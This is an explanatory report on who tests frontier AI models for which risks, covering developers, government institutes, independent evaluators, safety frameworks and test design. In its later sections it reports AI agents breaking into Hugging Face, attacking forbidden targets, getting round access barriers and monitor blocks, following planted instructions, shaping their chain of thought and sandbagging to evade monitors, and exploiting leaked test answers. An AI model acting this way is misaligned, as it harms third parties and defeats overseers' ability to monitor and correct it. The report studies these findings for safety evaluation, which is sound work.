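# Who tests AI models for which risks: how developers, government institutes and independent evaluators divide the work

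## Who tests frontier AI models, and what does it mean to cover a risk?

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Several kinds of organisation test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, both before and after release. For example, they test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, or whether it would act against the intentions of the people running it. These structured tests, usually called evaluations, measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing.

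Three groups test frontier AI models. Developers test the models they build. Government institutes are public bodies that test models from several developers; the best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Independent evaluators are non-governmental organisations outside the developer, whether or not the developer pays them.

### What each group has, and what it lacks

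Developers have direct access to their models, so their engineers can test them week by week during training and change them when a test reveals a problem. Much of the testing still happens inside these companies, partly because a final check before launch comes too late to fix much, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. But developers can't give outsiders a reason to believe the results. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own models. For example, managers with a launch date to meet can press the safety team to narrow a test or sign off early, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper also raises concerns about groupthink, which can occur even when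 everyone acts in good faith.

Government institutes have a public mandate and access to classified information. Some tests for biological or nuclear risks need classified data, and Thurnherr and colleagues judge that private firms would find it difficult to work with such data on a large scale, and impossible with the most sensitive material. Institutes can also draw on state expertise in less secret fields. UK AISI built its hardest series of hacking tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But institutes depend on developers for access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that UK AISI has no legal power to compel access, and in September 2026 Kelly (2026),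 in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that two of the most important developers might stop providing it. By December the institute was publishing results on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so access had not ended completely. Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough technical experts. Britain may be an exception, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with drawing top people into government on lower pay.

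Independent evaluators are separate from both developers and governments, and they can devote a whole organisation to one narrow kind of question. Thurnherr and colleagues also value these evaluators' freedom to try experimental methods that a public agency, careful with taxpayers' money, might avoid. However, their access to models is limited. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. Their independence is also open to question, because an evaluator that relies on developers for income has a motive to please them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raises doubts about the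 field's independence and the state of its science.

### How the arrangement arose

All of this is recent. The researcher Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, TIME reports. She went on to found METR, now one of the leading independent evaluators. OpenAI dates its own work with outside testers to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Britain set up its institute in November 2023 and the United States followed. One of the American institute's early staff told Lawfare that other countries started theirs after watching those two. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, and an international network links the institutes. For some time, outside evaluators typically tested finished models shortly before release. That began to change after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents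 (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers the same access as its employees, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* connects these agreements to political pressure and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments. At the end of that month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the companies UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

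### Domains, and three different questions about each

Testers sort their work into risk domains, which are classes of harm such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The boundaries between domains are a matter of convention. Brundage and colleagues place loss of control under "unintended system behavior", alongside accidents such as an AI system permanently deleting important files, but they acknowledge that other taxonomies treat it as a separate category. Two organisations can therefore publish different lists of risk domains while running much the same tests.

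Tests in the same domain can also have different aims. A capability test measures the most a model can do, so the tester pushes it as hard as possible, with better prompts, extra tools, sometimes additional training, and with any protective measures removed. This is called elicitation. UK AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, simulates the computer network of a fictional research company. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours without human help. Infosecurity Magazine adds that both this model and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The result shows what the models can do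 under those conditions, which the institute considers a minimum. It doesn't show whether the model on public sale would help a criminal or could get past a competent security team.

A propensity test measures what a model does when it has a choice. A model might be able to deceive its developer and never do it. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators with an agreement at OpenAI, is examining such questions there, including whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether models have attempted it during internal use. Elicitation is awkward here because the more a tester coaxes a model, the less its behaviour shows about ordinary use. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently outside it, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes.

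Safeguards stop a model from giving harmful help, for example by training it to refuse or by filtering its answers. A safeguard test measures how well they work against someone determined to get round them. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single questions and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves in real use. A model can refuse at first and then comply once the user has shifted the context over a long conversation.

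A good result on one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Strong safeguards on a very capable model are reassuring only while they remain in place, which isn't guaranteed. Thurnherr and colleagues advise testers to treat some closed models as if anyone could download them, since a company may one day lose control of the files.

### Four lines of coverage

"Coverage" means which risks somebody tests (domain), on which models, how thoroughly (depth), and at what stage of work.

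Dividing risks by domain is complicated because a model's performance can vary within a domain. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of roughly its first year, reports that model performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work. A model that does poorly in one area might still be dangerous in another.

The model line concerns which developer's model is tested, and which version of it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests on the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded work is now part of Apollo's own line of business, but its point about timing seems right. Brundage and colleagues also observe that companies frequently update their systems after release without letting outsiders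 test them again.

For depth, UK AISI's early account offers a usable scale. The institute described three tiers, with a worrying result in one triggering the next:

- Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. It reaches many areas, with low confidence that the model has shown its best.
- Standard testing takes one to two weeks and adds elicitation by hand, new ways of attacking the safeguards, and some red-teaming, in which experts probe the model freely.
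- Elevated testing takes several weeks, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes experiments on human volunteers.

The institute presented these tiers as an ideal it was working towards. It did not yet know how often a light test finds no cause for concern when a heavier one would have. This is a serious gap because the scheme depends on light tests to detect signs of risk.

Testing can be divided into three stages: developing a test, running it and interpreting the result. Developing a test means working out how harm could come about, then turning that account into tasks and a way to score them. Interpreting the result means judging whether the score is cause for concern. Different organisations can take on different stages. OpenAI, for instance, lists three kinds of work done by outsiders: independent evaluations, sessions in which experts try the model on real tasks from their field,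 and reviews of OpenAI's own methods and reading of the risk. Someone reviewing the methods might find an important mistake without ever using the model. Thurnherr and colleagues, who propose nine criteria for deciding who should develop which test, warn that the stages are hard to separate, because someone who doesn't know how a test was developed may misread its score.

### Three ways to cover biological weapons

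In a hypothetical example, a developer, a government institute and an independent evaluator all say that they cover biological weapons. The example uses real kinds of test that UK AISI or Thurnherr and colleagues describe.

During training, the developer tests each new version of its model on a large set of automatically scored questions about laboratory methods to see whether the score is rising. This is a broad, light capability test, and the developer performs all three stages itself.

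The institute tests one version shortly before release. Its specialists have deep access to the model and spend weeks trying to extract detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. They use classified knowledge to judge whether the answers would work. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies develop this kind of test in-house because the information and the access are so sensitive.

The independent evaluator runs a human uplift study. Volunteers attempt harmless tasks that stand in for steps towards a weapon, some with the model's help and others with only an internet search, and the evaluator compares their results. The study requires biosecurity expertise, which few people have, but for an ordinary closed model it doesn't require classified information or special access. The public version of the model has its safeguards on, so a study that uses it measures how much the product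 as sold helps a novice.

These tests can easily give conflicting results without anyone having made an error. A model could answer the developer's questions very well, or give the institute's specialists alarming answers, and still be of no use to volunteers who don't know what to ask. A chart that gave each organisation one tick for biological weapons would hide the fact that the three tested different questions and that two of them tested only a single version of the model.

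### Repetition and silence

Sometimes two organisations run the same test. This is replication if the second test is meant to check the first result, and duplication if it only repeats the test and adds little information. The difference depends on what someone could reasonably doubt about the first result. If a developer reports that its model fails a set of virology questions, an institute that asks the same questions in the same way and sees the same failure has confirmed that the developer reported honestly. That is useful because the developer has a conflict of interest, though repeating the test several more times may not be worthwhile. An institute that writes its own prompts, gives the model better tools and still sees it fail has learned more, because it has checked whether the developer's engineers tried hard enough.

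In its early account, UK AISI says it prefers areas where it will not duplicate work elsewhere, but it also sees "immense and compound value" in several parties attacking the same problem from different angles. The two statements are consistent if duplication is distinguished from replication.

A domain may lack published results because nobody tests it, or because somebody does and keeps the findings private. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests at release, often leave out the method and sometimes don't name the outside evaluators. Developers also withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since those details could help an attacker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) identifies testing before release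 as one of the areas where the public lacks information.

Contracts also affect what evaluators can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms under which Apollo works at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

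The public record is therefore probably least reliable for the weapons domains, where testers have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing results on a harm such as emotional dependence on chatbots would not help an attacker, so a lack of published results is somewhat better evidence that nobody has tested for it, although a company might also withhold an embarrassing finding. As a partial remedy, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to register certain internal safety tests in advance. Officials would then know that a test took place even if its results stayed secret.

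## How could the work be assigned in principle?

The memo by Thurnherr and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford published in January 2025, sets out a method for deciding which organisation should develop which test. Some of the fifteen authors worked for organisations that might receive this work, including UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risks. The memo also recommends more money for outside evaluators, which could benefit some of the authors' employers.

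### Four ways to get a test built

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four arrangements:

- A government institute develops the test alone. It can use classified information, keep the test secure and work independently of AI companies. However, this is expensive and does little to help other organisations learn how to build tests.
- An institute develops the test together with paid contractors. The contractors bring specialist knowledge, and the institute can still oversee the work and draw on classified information. This is also expensive, and the partners have to spend time coordinating.
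- A third party develops the test with money from an institute, a foundation or an AI company. Several groups can work on the same problem and check one another's results, and they can try methods that might fail. But the funder sees less of the work, so it may not notice a poor test, and the third party is less accountable to the public.
- The AI company develops the test itself. It already has the expertise and the model, which keeps costs down, but it benefits if the test makes the model look safe.

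The memo argues for outside developers partly because the work would stop if an institute built every important test and then lost its budget. In the long run, the memo favours having governments mainly supervise a market of independent test developers, though it says public money will probably be needed for the first few years.

### Conflicts of interest

AI companies stand to gain the most from their models, so one could argue that they should pay for the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues mention this argument but warn against extending it to running the tests. A company could choose a test that its model will pass, or interpret a bad score generously. It could also prompt or train the model to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. How much this conflict of interest matters depends on how severe the harm would be and whether an outsider could check the result.

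Hiring an outsider doesn't remove the conflict. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein et al., 2024) points out that an auditor selected by the company has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be selected again. If a public body selects the auditor, the auditor has a reason to do good work. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator might struggle to stay below such a limit.

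Forbidding companies from paying more for good results also isn't enough, because an evaluator may still believe that its next contract, or its access to the next model, depends on pleasing the developer. The worry about access applies even to evaluators that take no fee. Staff can have conflicts too, since many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding a direct stake and make everyone else disclose theirs, because excluding all shareholders might leave too few qualified people.

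Influences other than developers' money could also bias evaluators. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries about evaluators' close ties to the wider AI safety movement and about incentives that favour less helpful tests. An evaluator whose donors expect models to be dangerous could be biased in the opposite direction from one that depends on developers' fees.

One remedy the Oxford memo proposes is for government institutes to negotiate access on behalf of evaluators. Evaluators would then depend less on the developer's goodwill, and officials could see what the contract allowed. This would help with access only if the developer had a reason to accept the institute's terms.

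### What other industries do

Governments could run every test if conflicts of interest were the only concern. To see why they don't do so in other industries, Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and found a trade-off between independence and efficiency. The regimes included those for aviation, medical devices, company accounts, credit ratings, radio equipment and cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

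Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking is costly, and the audit uncovers sensitive information. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation are examples. Private firms do most of the auditing of radio equipment, because there are too many kinds of device for a public body to test each one and a faulty device does comparatively little harm.

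Stein and colleagues recommend that policymakers first ask how critical an audit is, then who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, and then choose the type of auditor to match. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could run standard benchmarks and check companies' security and management.

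The comparison leaves open how critical AI is. The researchers scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors and averaged the scores. Accounting and radio equipment each scored 1.43, and nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66. AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might be about as critical as the credit-rating industry or more critical than nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can accept the method and still conclude that private auditors should do most of the work.

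The scores are also rough. For example, the researchers used salaries to measure how rare a skill is, and the number of news search results to measure public concern. They leave open whether the choice of auditor affects how well a regime works. Heavy public involvement doesn't guarantee success. Aviation scores high on it, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

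Public testing also requires many people. Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing if the risks proved critical. Brundage and colleagues estimated that, at the end of 2025, all the non-profit evaluators and government institutes together had perhaps a few hundred specialists. They conclude that private organisations should carry out most audits while governments set and enforce the rules. They also see an advantage in not giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. The disagreement is largely about whether governments can hire fast enough. It matters less for tests that depend on state secrets, because private auditors can't easily replace the state there.

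### Sorting tests in two steps

Thurnherr and colleagues adapt this framework to the development of tests. Their abstract promises nine criteria, but the memo itself numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise about the harm is
- how sensitive the information is, and whether developers of the test need security clearance
- how urgently somebody needs the test
- how well the incentives of the test's developer match the public's interest in preventing the harm

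The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the developer of the test needs
- how much the test costs to develop
- how rare the necessary technical skills are
- how easily someone else can verify that the test works

Some of these can outweigh others. If a harm could occur soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build a test fastest should do it. The access testers need depends partly on how the company plans to release the model. If anyone will be able to download and retrain it, the people developing a misuse test need to be able to retrain it too. Deep access is risky, because each outside organisation that receives it is another target for hackers. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, consider the security of such access poorly understood, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

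The first step in sorting the candidates is to rule out anyone who lacks the expertise, clearance, access or money to develop the test. The second is to choose the most suitable of those who remain. To choose, Thurnherr and colleagues ask who would be fastest and who is independent enough given the severity of the risk. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, they also ask whether a public body could tell if the finished test didn't work, and how long that would take. A company can therefore still be a reasonable choice despite its conflict of interest if others can easily check its test.

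### Three worked examples

The memo applies the method to three tests, one of which measures whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The testers have almost complete access to the model and try hard to draw out what it can do. The developer also has that access, so access alone doesn't rule out the developer as the tester. But Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should develop this test in-house, mainly because it may require classified information, which private organisations find hard to handle. The severity of the harm is a further reason not to rely on a company's test of its own model.

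In another example, an uplift study with volunteers tests whether a model helps people towards a biological weapon by explaining information that is already public. The study needs biosecurity specialists but no secrets or special access, so the government institute loses its main advantage. The model might also help in many ways, all of them uncertain, so it is risky to depend on one group's idea of what to test. The recommendation is to fund several third parties, and possibly to require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

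In the remaining example, testers assess the risk of cyber misuse but can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Most of the necessary information is unclassified, and cybersecurity experts work both inside and outside government, so many organisations could do the testing. The recommendation is therefore the same as for the uplift study.

The memo assigns tests by what each one requires, rather than giving all weapons tests to governments and all hacking tests to private evaluators. So two tests for biological weapons go to different kinds of organisation, while a biological test and a cyber test go to the same kind.

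It can also change when those requirements change. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, reports in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that Executive Order 14409 establishes a classified US government framework for assessing models' cyber capabilities. This differs from the memo's answer for cyber misuse but is consistent with the method, because classified tests favour the state. But governments decide what to classify, so they partly control what makes them the best candidate. The proposal FAS published calls for independent assessment alongside the government's internal process.

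### Where the method falls short

The method starts with a test that somebody has already thought of. A test for emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, would probably need no classified information or special access, so the two steps would point towards outside researchers. But the steps wouldn't get anyone to pay for the test, and they wouldn't reveal that it was missing. Thurnherr and colleagues come closer to addressing this problem when they suggest that governments require companies to report which tests they have developed or run. Officials could then look for gaps.

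Assigning tests one at a time can also overload the people who develop them. Every biological test might sensibly go to the same small group of specialists, who couldn't do them all. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Anyone planning for many risks would therefore have to decide which tests to postpone, and the memo's only advice on this is to handle urgent tests first.

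Another limitation is that the memo is mainly about developing tests. A university group could write excellent questions without access to the model. But using those questions before the model's release requires access, and someone must then decide whether the score is alarming. The group that wrote the questions may be badly placed to do either. Stein and colleagues designed their three steps mainly for gathering and judging evidence, and thought that all types of auditor might help develop the methods. The case for restricting who does the work is therefore stronger for running a test and interpreting its result than for writing the test.

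The memo also doesn't give anyone the authority to assign the work. An institute can develop its own tests and fund other people's, but UK AISI, for example, can't compel a company to provide a model. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes, covers how third-party evaluators should select their evaluations, which may improve their choices but leaves the decision to them. Accreditation or audit laws could give a public body more control.

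Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every decision. They note that many of its criteria depend on poorly understood questions, such as how large each risk is, and that the answers will change as models improve and new risks and methods appear. Countries also differ in their budgets, expertise and secrecy rules, they add, so the same test could reasonably go to a government institute in one country and a private evaluator in another.

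These differences could be an advantage if countries specialise. The memo suggests that institutes in countries with frontier developers could concentrate on tests that need deep access, and perhaps develop and run the most critical ones for institutes elsewhere. The other institutes would then not need to negotiate for the same access or build the same expertise. But they would have to trust a foreign government's tests of companies in which that government may have a strong economic or military interest, and secrecy rules might keep them from seeing the evidence.

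## Which risks do developers test for themselves?

Each developer chooses which risks to test and sets out its choices in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's policy on catastrophic risks. It lists the risk domains the company monitors and usually sets thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk that call for stronger safeguards. A system card can also report tests for risks that the framework leaves out, but the developer has not necessarily committed to act on those results.

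*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it's unclear what would count as a violation.

### The domains at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to assess three "tracked categories" in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026): biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do AI research. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's ratings for its two new models, including the first High rating in self-improvement for a model it has released.

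Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists three areas the company assessed under this policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and development, and high-stakes misalignment. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, which is one way people could lose control of it.

| Risk domain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
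|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Formal threshold; both GPT-6.2 models reached Critical | Reports tests, but outside the areas named under its policy |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Formal threshold; both GPT-6.2 models reached High | Assesses it under its policy |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not a tracked category | Not among the areas named under its policy |
| Automation of AI research | Formal threshold; GPT-6.2 Astra reached High, GPT-6.2 Sol did not | Assesses it under its policy |
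| Misalignment or loss of control | Reports many tests, but it is not a tracked category | Assesses it under its policy |
| Manipulation | Not a tracked category; reports tests of emotional reliance | Not among the areas named under its policy |

The entries for nuclear weapons and manipulation mean only that the companies do not list these domains separately. Company staff may still test for them.

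Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists both include biology, chemistry and AI research. They differ most on misalignment, which Anthropic's policy covers and OpenAI tests for at length outside its tracked categories. OpenAI tracks cyber risk, while Anthropic tests for it outside its policy. In September, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on at least four sets of hacking problems.

Cyber and biology risks also affect who can use a model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in those two domains, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use Mythos. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon to people who defend computer networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), and worked with the US government on testing before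 release.

### How OpenAI rates a model on biology

OpenAI combines several tests with a good deal of judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a formal threshold, as its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows for biology.

The tests for the High level focus on laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four sets of questions and compared its scores with those of human experts. For three sets, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert who outscores 80% of their peers. For the fourth, on tacit knowledge, the threshold is the score the experts' most common answers would earn.

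| Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 on troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 on errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four thresholds and treated it as High as a precaution. Astra passed the tacit knowledge threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI does this because its safety training teaches models to decline some questions they could answer, so the raw score could understate what they know. The adjusted score is an upper bound, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

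None of these four sets directly measures whether Astra would help someone in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that further studies with people doing laboratory work could change its conclusion.

A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI can't test this directly, so it uses harmless prediction tasks as stand-ins. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein will affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on this task, below the threshold of 0.60, and also fell short on the other three. OpenAI describes the thresholds for its three newest tasks as preliminary and difficult to set. They are based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

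Tests can also reveal their answers by accident. In an older task, the model had to find proteins that would bind to a target, and OpenAI withheld how many of the five candidates were correct. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a variable name containing "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

OpenAI gives biological and chemical risks a single rating. It prioritises biology tests and bases the rating on them because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. This is a reasonable use of limited testing time if models' abilities in the two fields rise together, but a model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at virology could get too low a rating.

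### Cyber and misalignment tests overlap

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, based on internal tests and expert assessments. By the launch in September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

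An ability like this makes misalignment more dangerous, because a model that can break into well-protected systems might do so on its own initiative. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises. Anthropic reports ExploitGym among its tests of cyber ability, and OpenAI adapted it to test propensity as well. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and hid a second target in the surrounding test equipment. A well-behaved model would leave that target alone however often it failed at its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts.

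OpenAI ran other tests of whether its models respect limits:

- In simulated office work, a model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
- A second AI model blocks an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never tried.
- A model finds a message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed them 52% of the time. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

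OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI reads this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told models to reason in a particular style or avoid certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could more easily hide signs of misbehaviour. When told to, Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it asked the model to evade monitoring.

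OpenAI has no High or Critical level for misalignment, but it has made two commitments that work somewhat like thresholds. Since the summer, a model has had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff can use it as a coding agent. OpenAI has also promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

Anthropic does assess misalignment under its policy. It had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. By September the company was less sure, citing incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

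### Everyday harms

OpenAI tests for many less catastrophic risks. When testing GPT-6 Astra, it simulated long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, with an artificial user that adapted to the model's replies. It checked six kinds of risk to users under 18, including eating disorders and sexual content. It also measured factual errors, the quality of health advice, and how often the model gave a false account of its own work.

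For most of these tests, OpenAI compares the new model with the previous one. Astra did better than Sol on emotional reliance, for example. The comparison shows whether the new model is better or worse, but not how much emotional reliance would be too much. OpenAI also deliberately picks difficult conversations, so the error rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

### What twelve frameworks leave out

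Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, examined the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They published the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

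Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%.

Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Their frameworks tend to concentrate on predefined categories, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and don't describe a process for noticing new threats, such as open-ended red-teaming.

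The low scores measure companies against an ideal based on a risk management proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the study. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

OpenAI's tests of communication between agents illustrate both the problem and the limits of the study. They cover a risk outside the company's tracked categories, but OpenAI developed them using what it had learned from the Hugging Face incident, where agents had already worked together in ways nobody intended. A search for unknown risks is meant to find such behaviour before it harms another company.

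Framework revisions since the study don't seem to have added many domains. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 early in 2026. It named three areas in May, and OpenAI had three tracked categories in November. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi sees flexibility as the fundamental design principle of version 3.0 and criticises Anthropic for breaking promises that people had relied on. Flexibility might help Anthropic add a new risk quickly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has neglected one.

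### What this does to demand for outside testing

Developers also need outside help in the few domains they all concentrate on, partly because old tests need replacing. OpenAI thinks two of its four High-level biology tests may have become too easy to be informative, and it has just replaced two of its Critical-level tests with three new ones. The new tests use unpublished laboratory results from outside scientists, because a model can't have seen the answers during training. As long as OpenAI has a biology threshold, it will need more people who can supply such material.

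Developers also bring in outsiders to check their models. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities before release, including on versions without the usual biology safeguards. OpenAI also had UK AISI and Apollo Research examine the model's alignment. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried to hijack Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages. Neither alignment nor this kind of attack is a tracked category, so demand for outside testing isn't limited to risks with formal thresholds.

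The same specialists can contribute to both a developer's own tests and an outside evaluation. SecureBio supplied the 322 virology questions in OpenAI's own test, then carried out the outside evaluation, which went well beyond those questions to cover longer tasks, refusals and manual testing. Still, if SecureBio were wrong about which laboratory skills matter most, both could share the mistake.

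An evaluator with a good test for a risk that developers don't prioritise is in a weaker position. The developer's release decisions may not depend on the result, which would give it little reason to pay for the test or provide early access to the model. The evaluator would probably need money from a government or foundation, and might have to test the public version after release.

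## Which risks do the British and American institutes test, and why?

The British and American institutes give most attention to risks that developers already prioritise, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, although they could use public money to test risks that developers neglect. This focus is deliberate, as in 2025 each government narrowed its institute's stated purpose and gave national security as a reason.

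### From Safety to Security in Britain

When Britain launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its remit ranged from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to people losing control of AI altogether. Its first tests, whose results it published in May 2024, covered only models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards.

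Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing in other ways.

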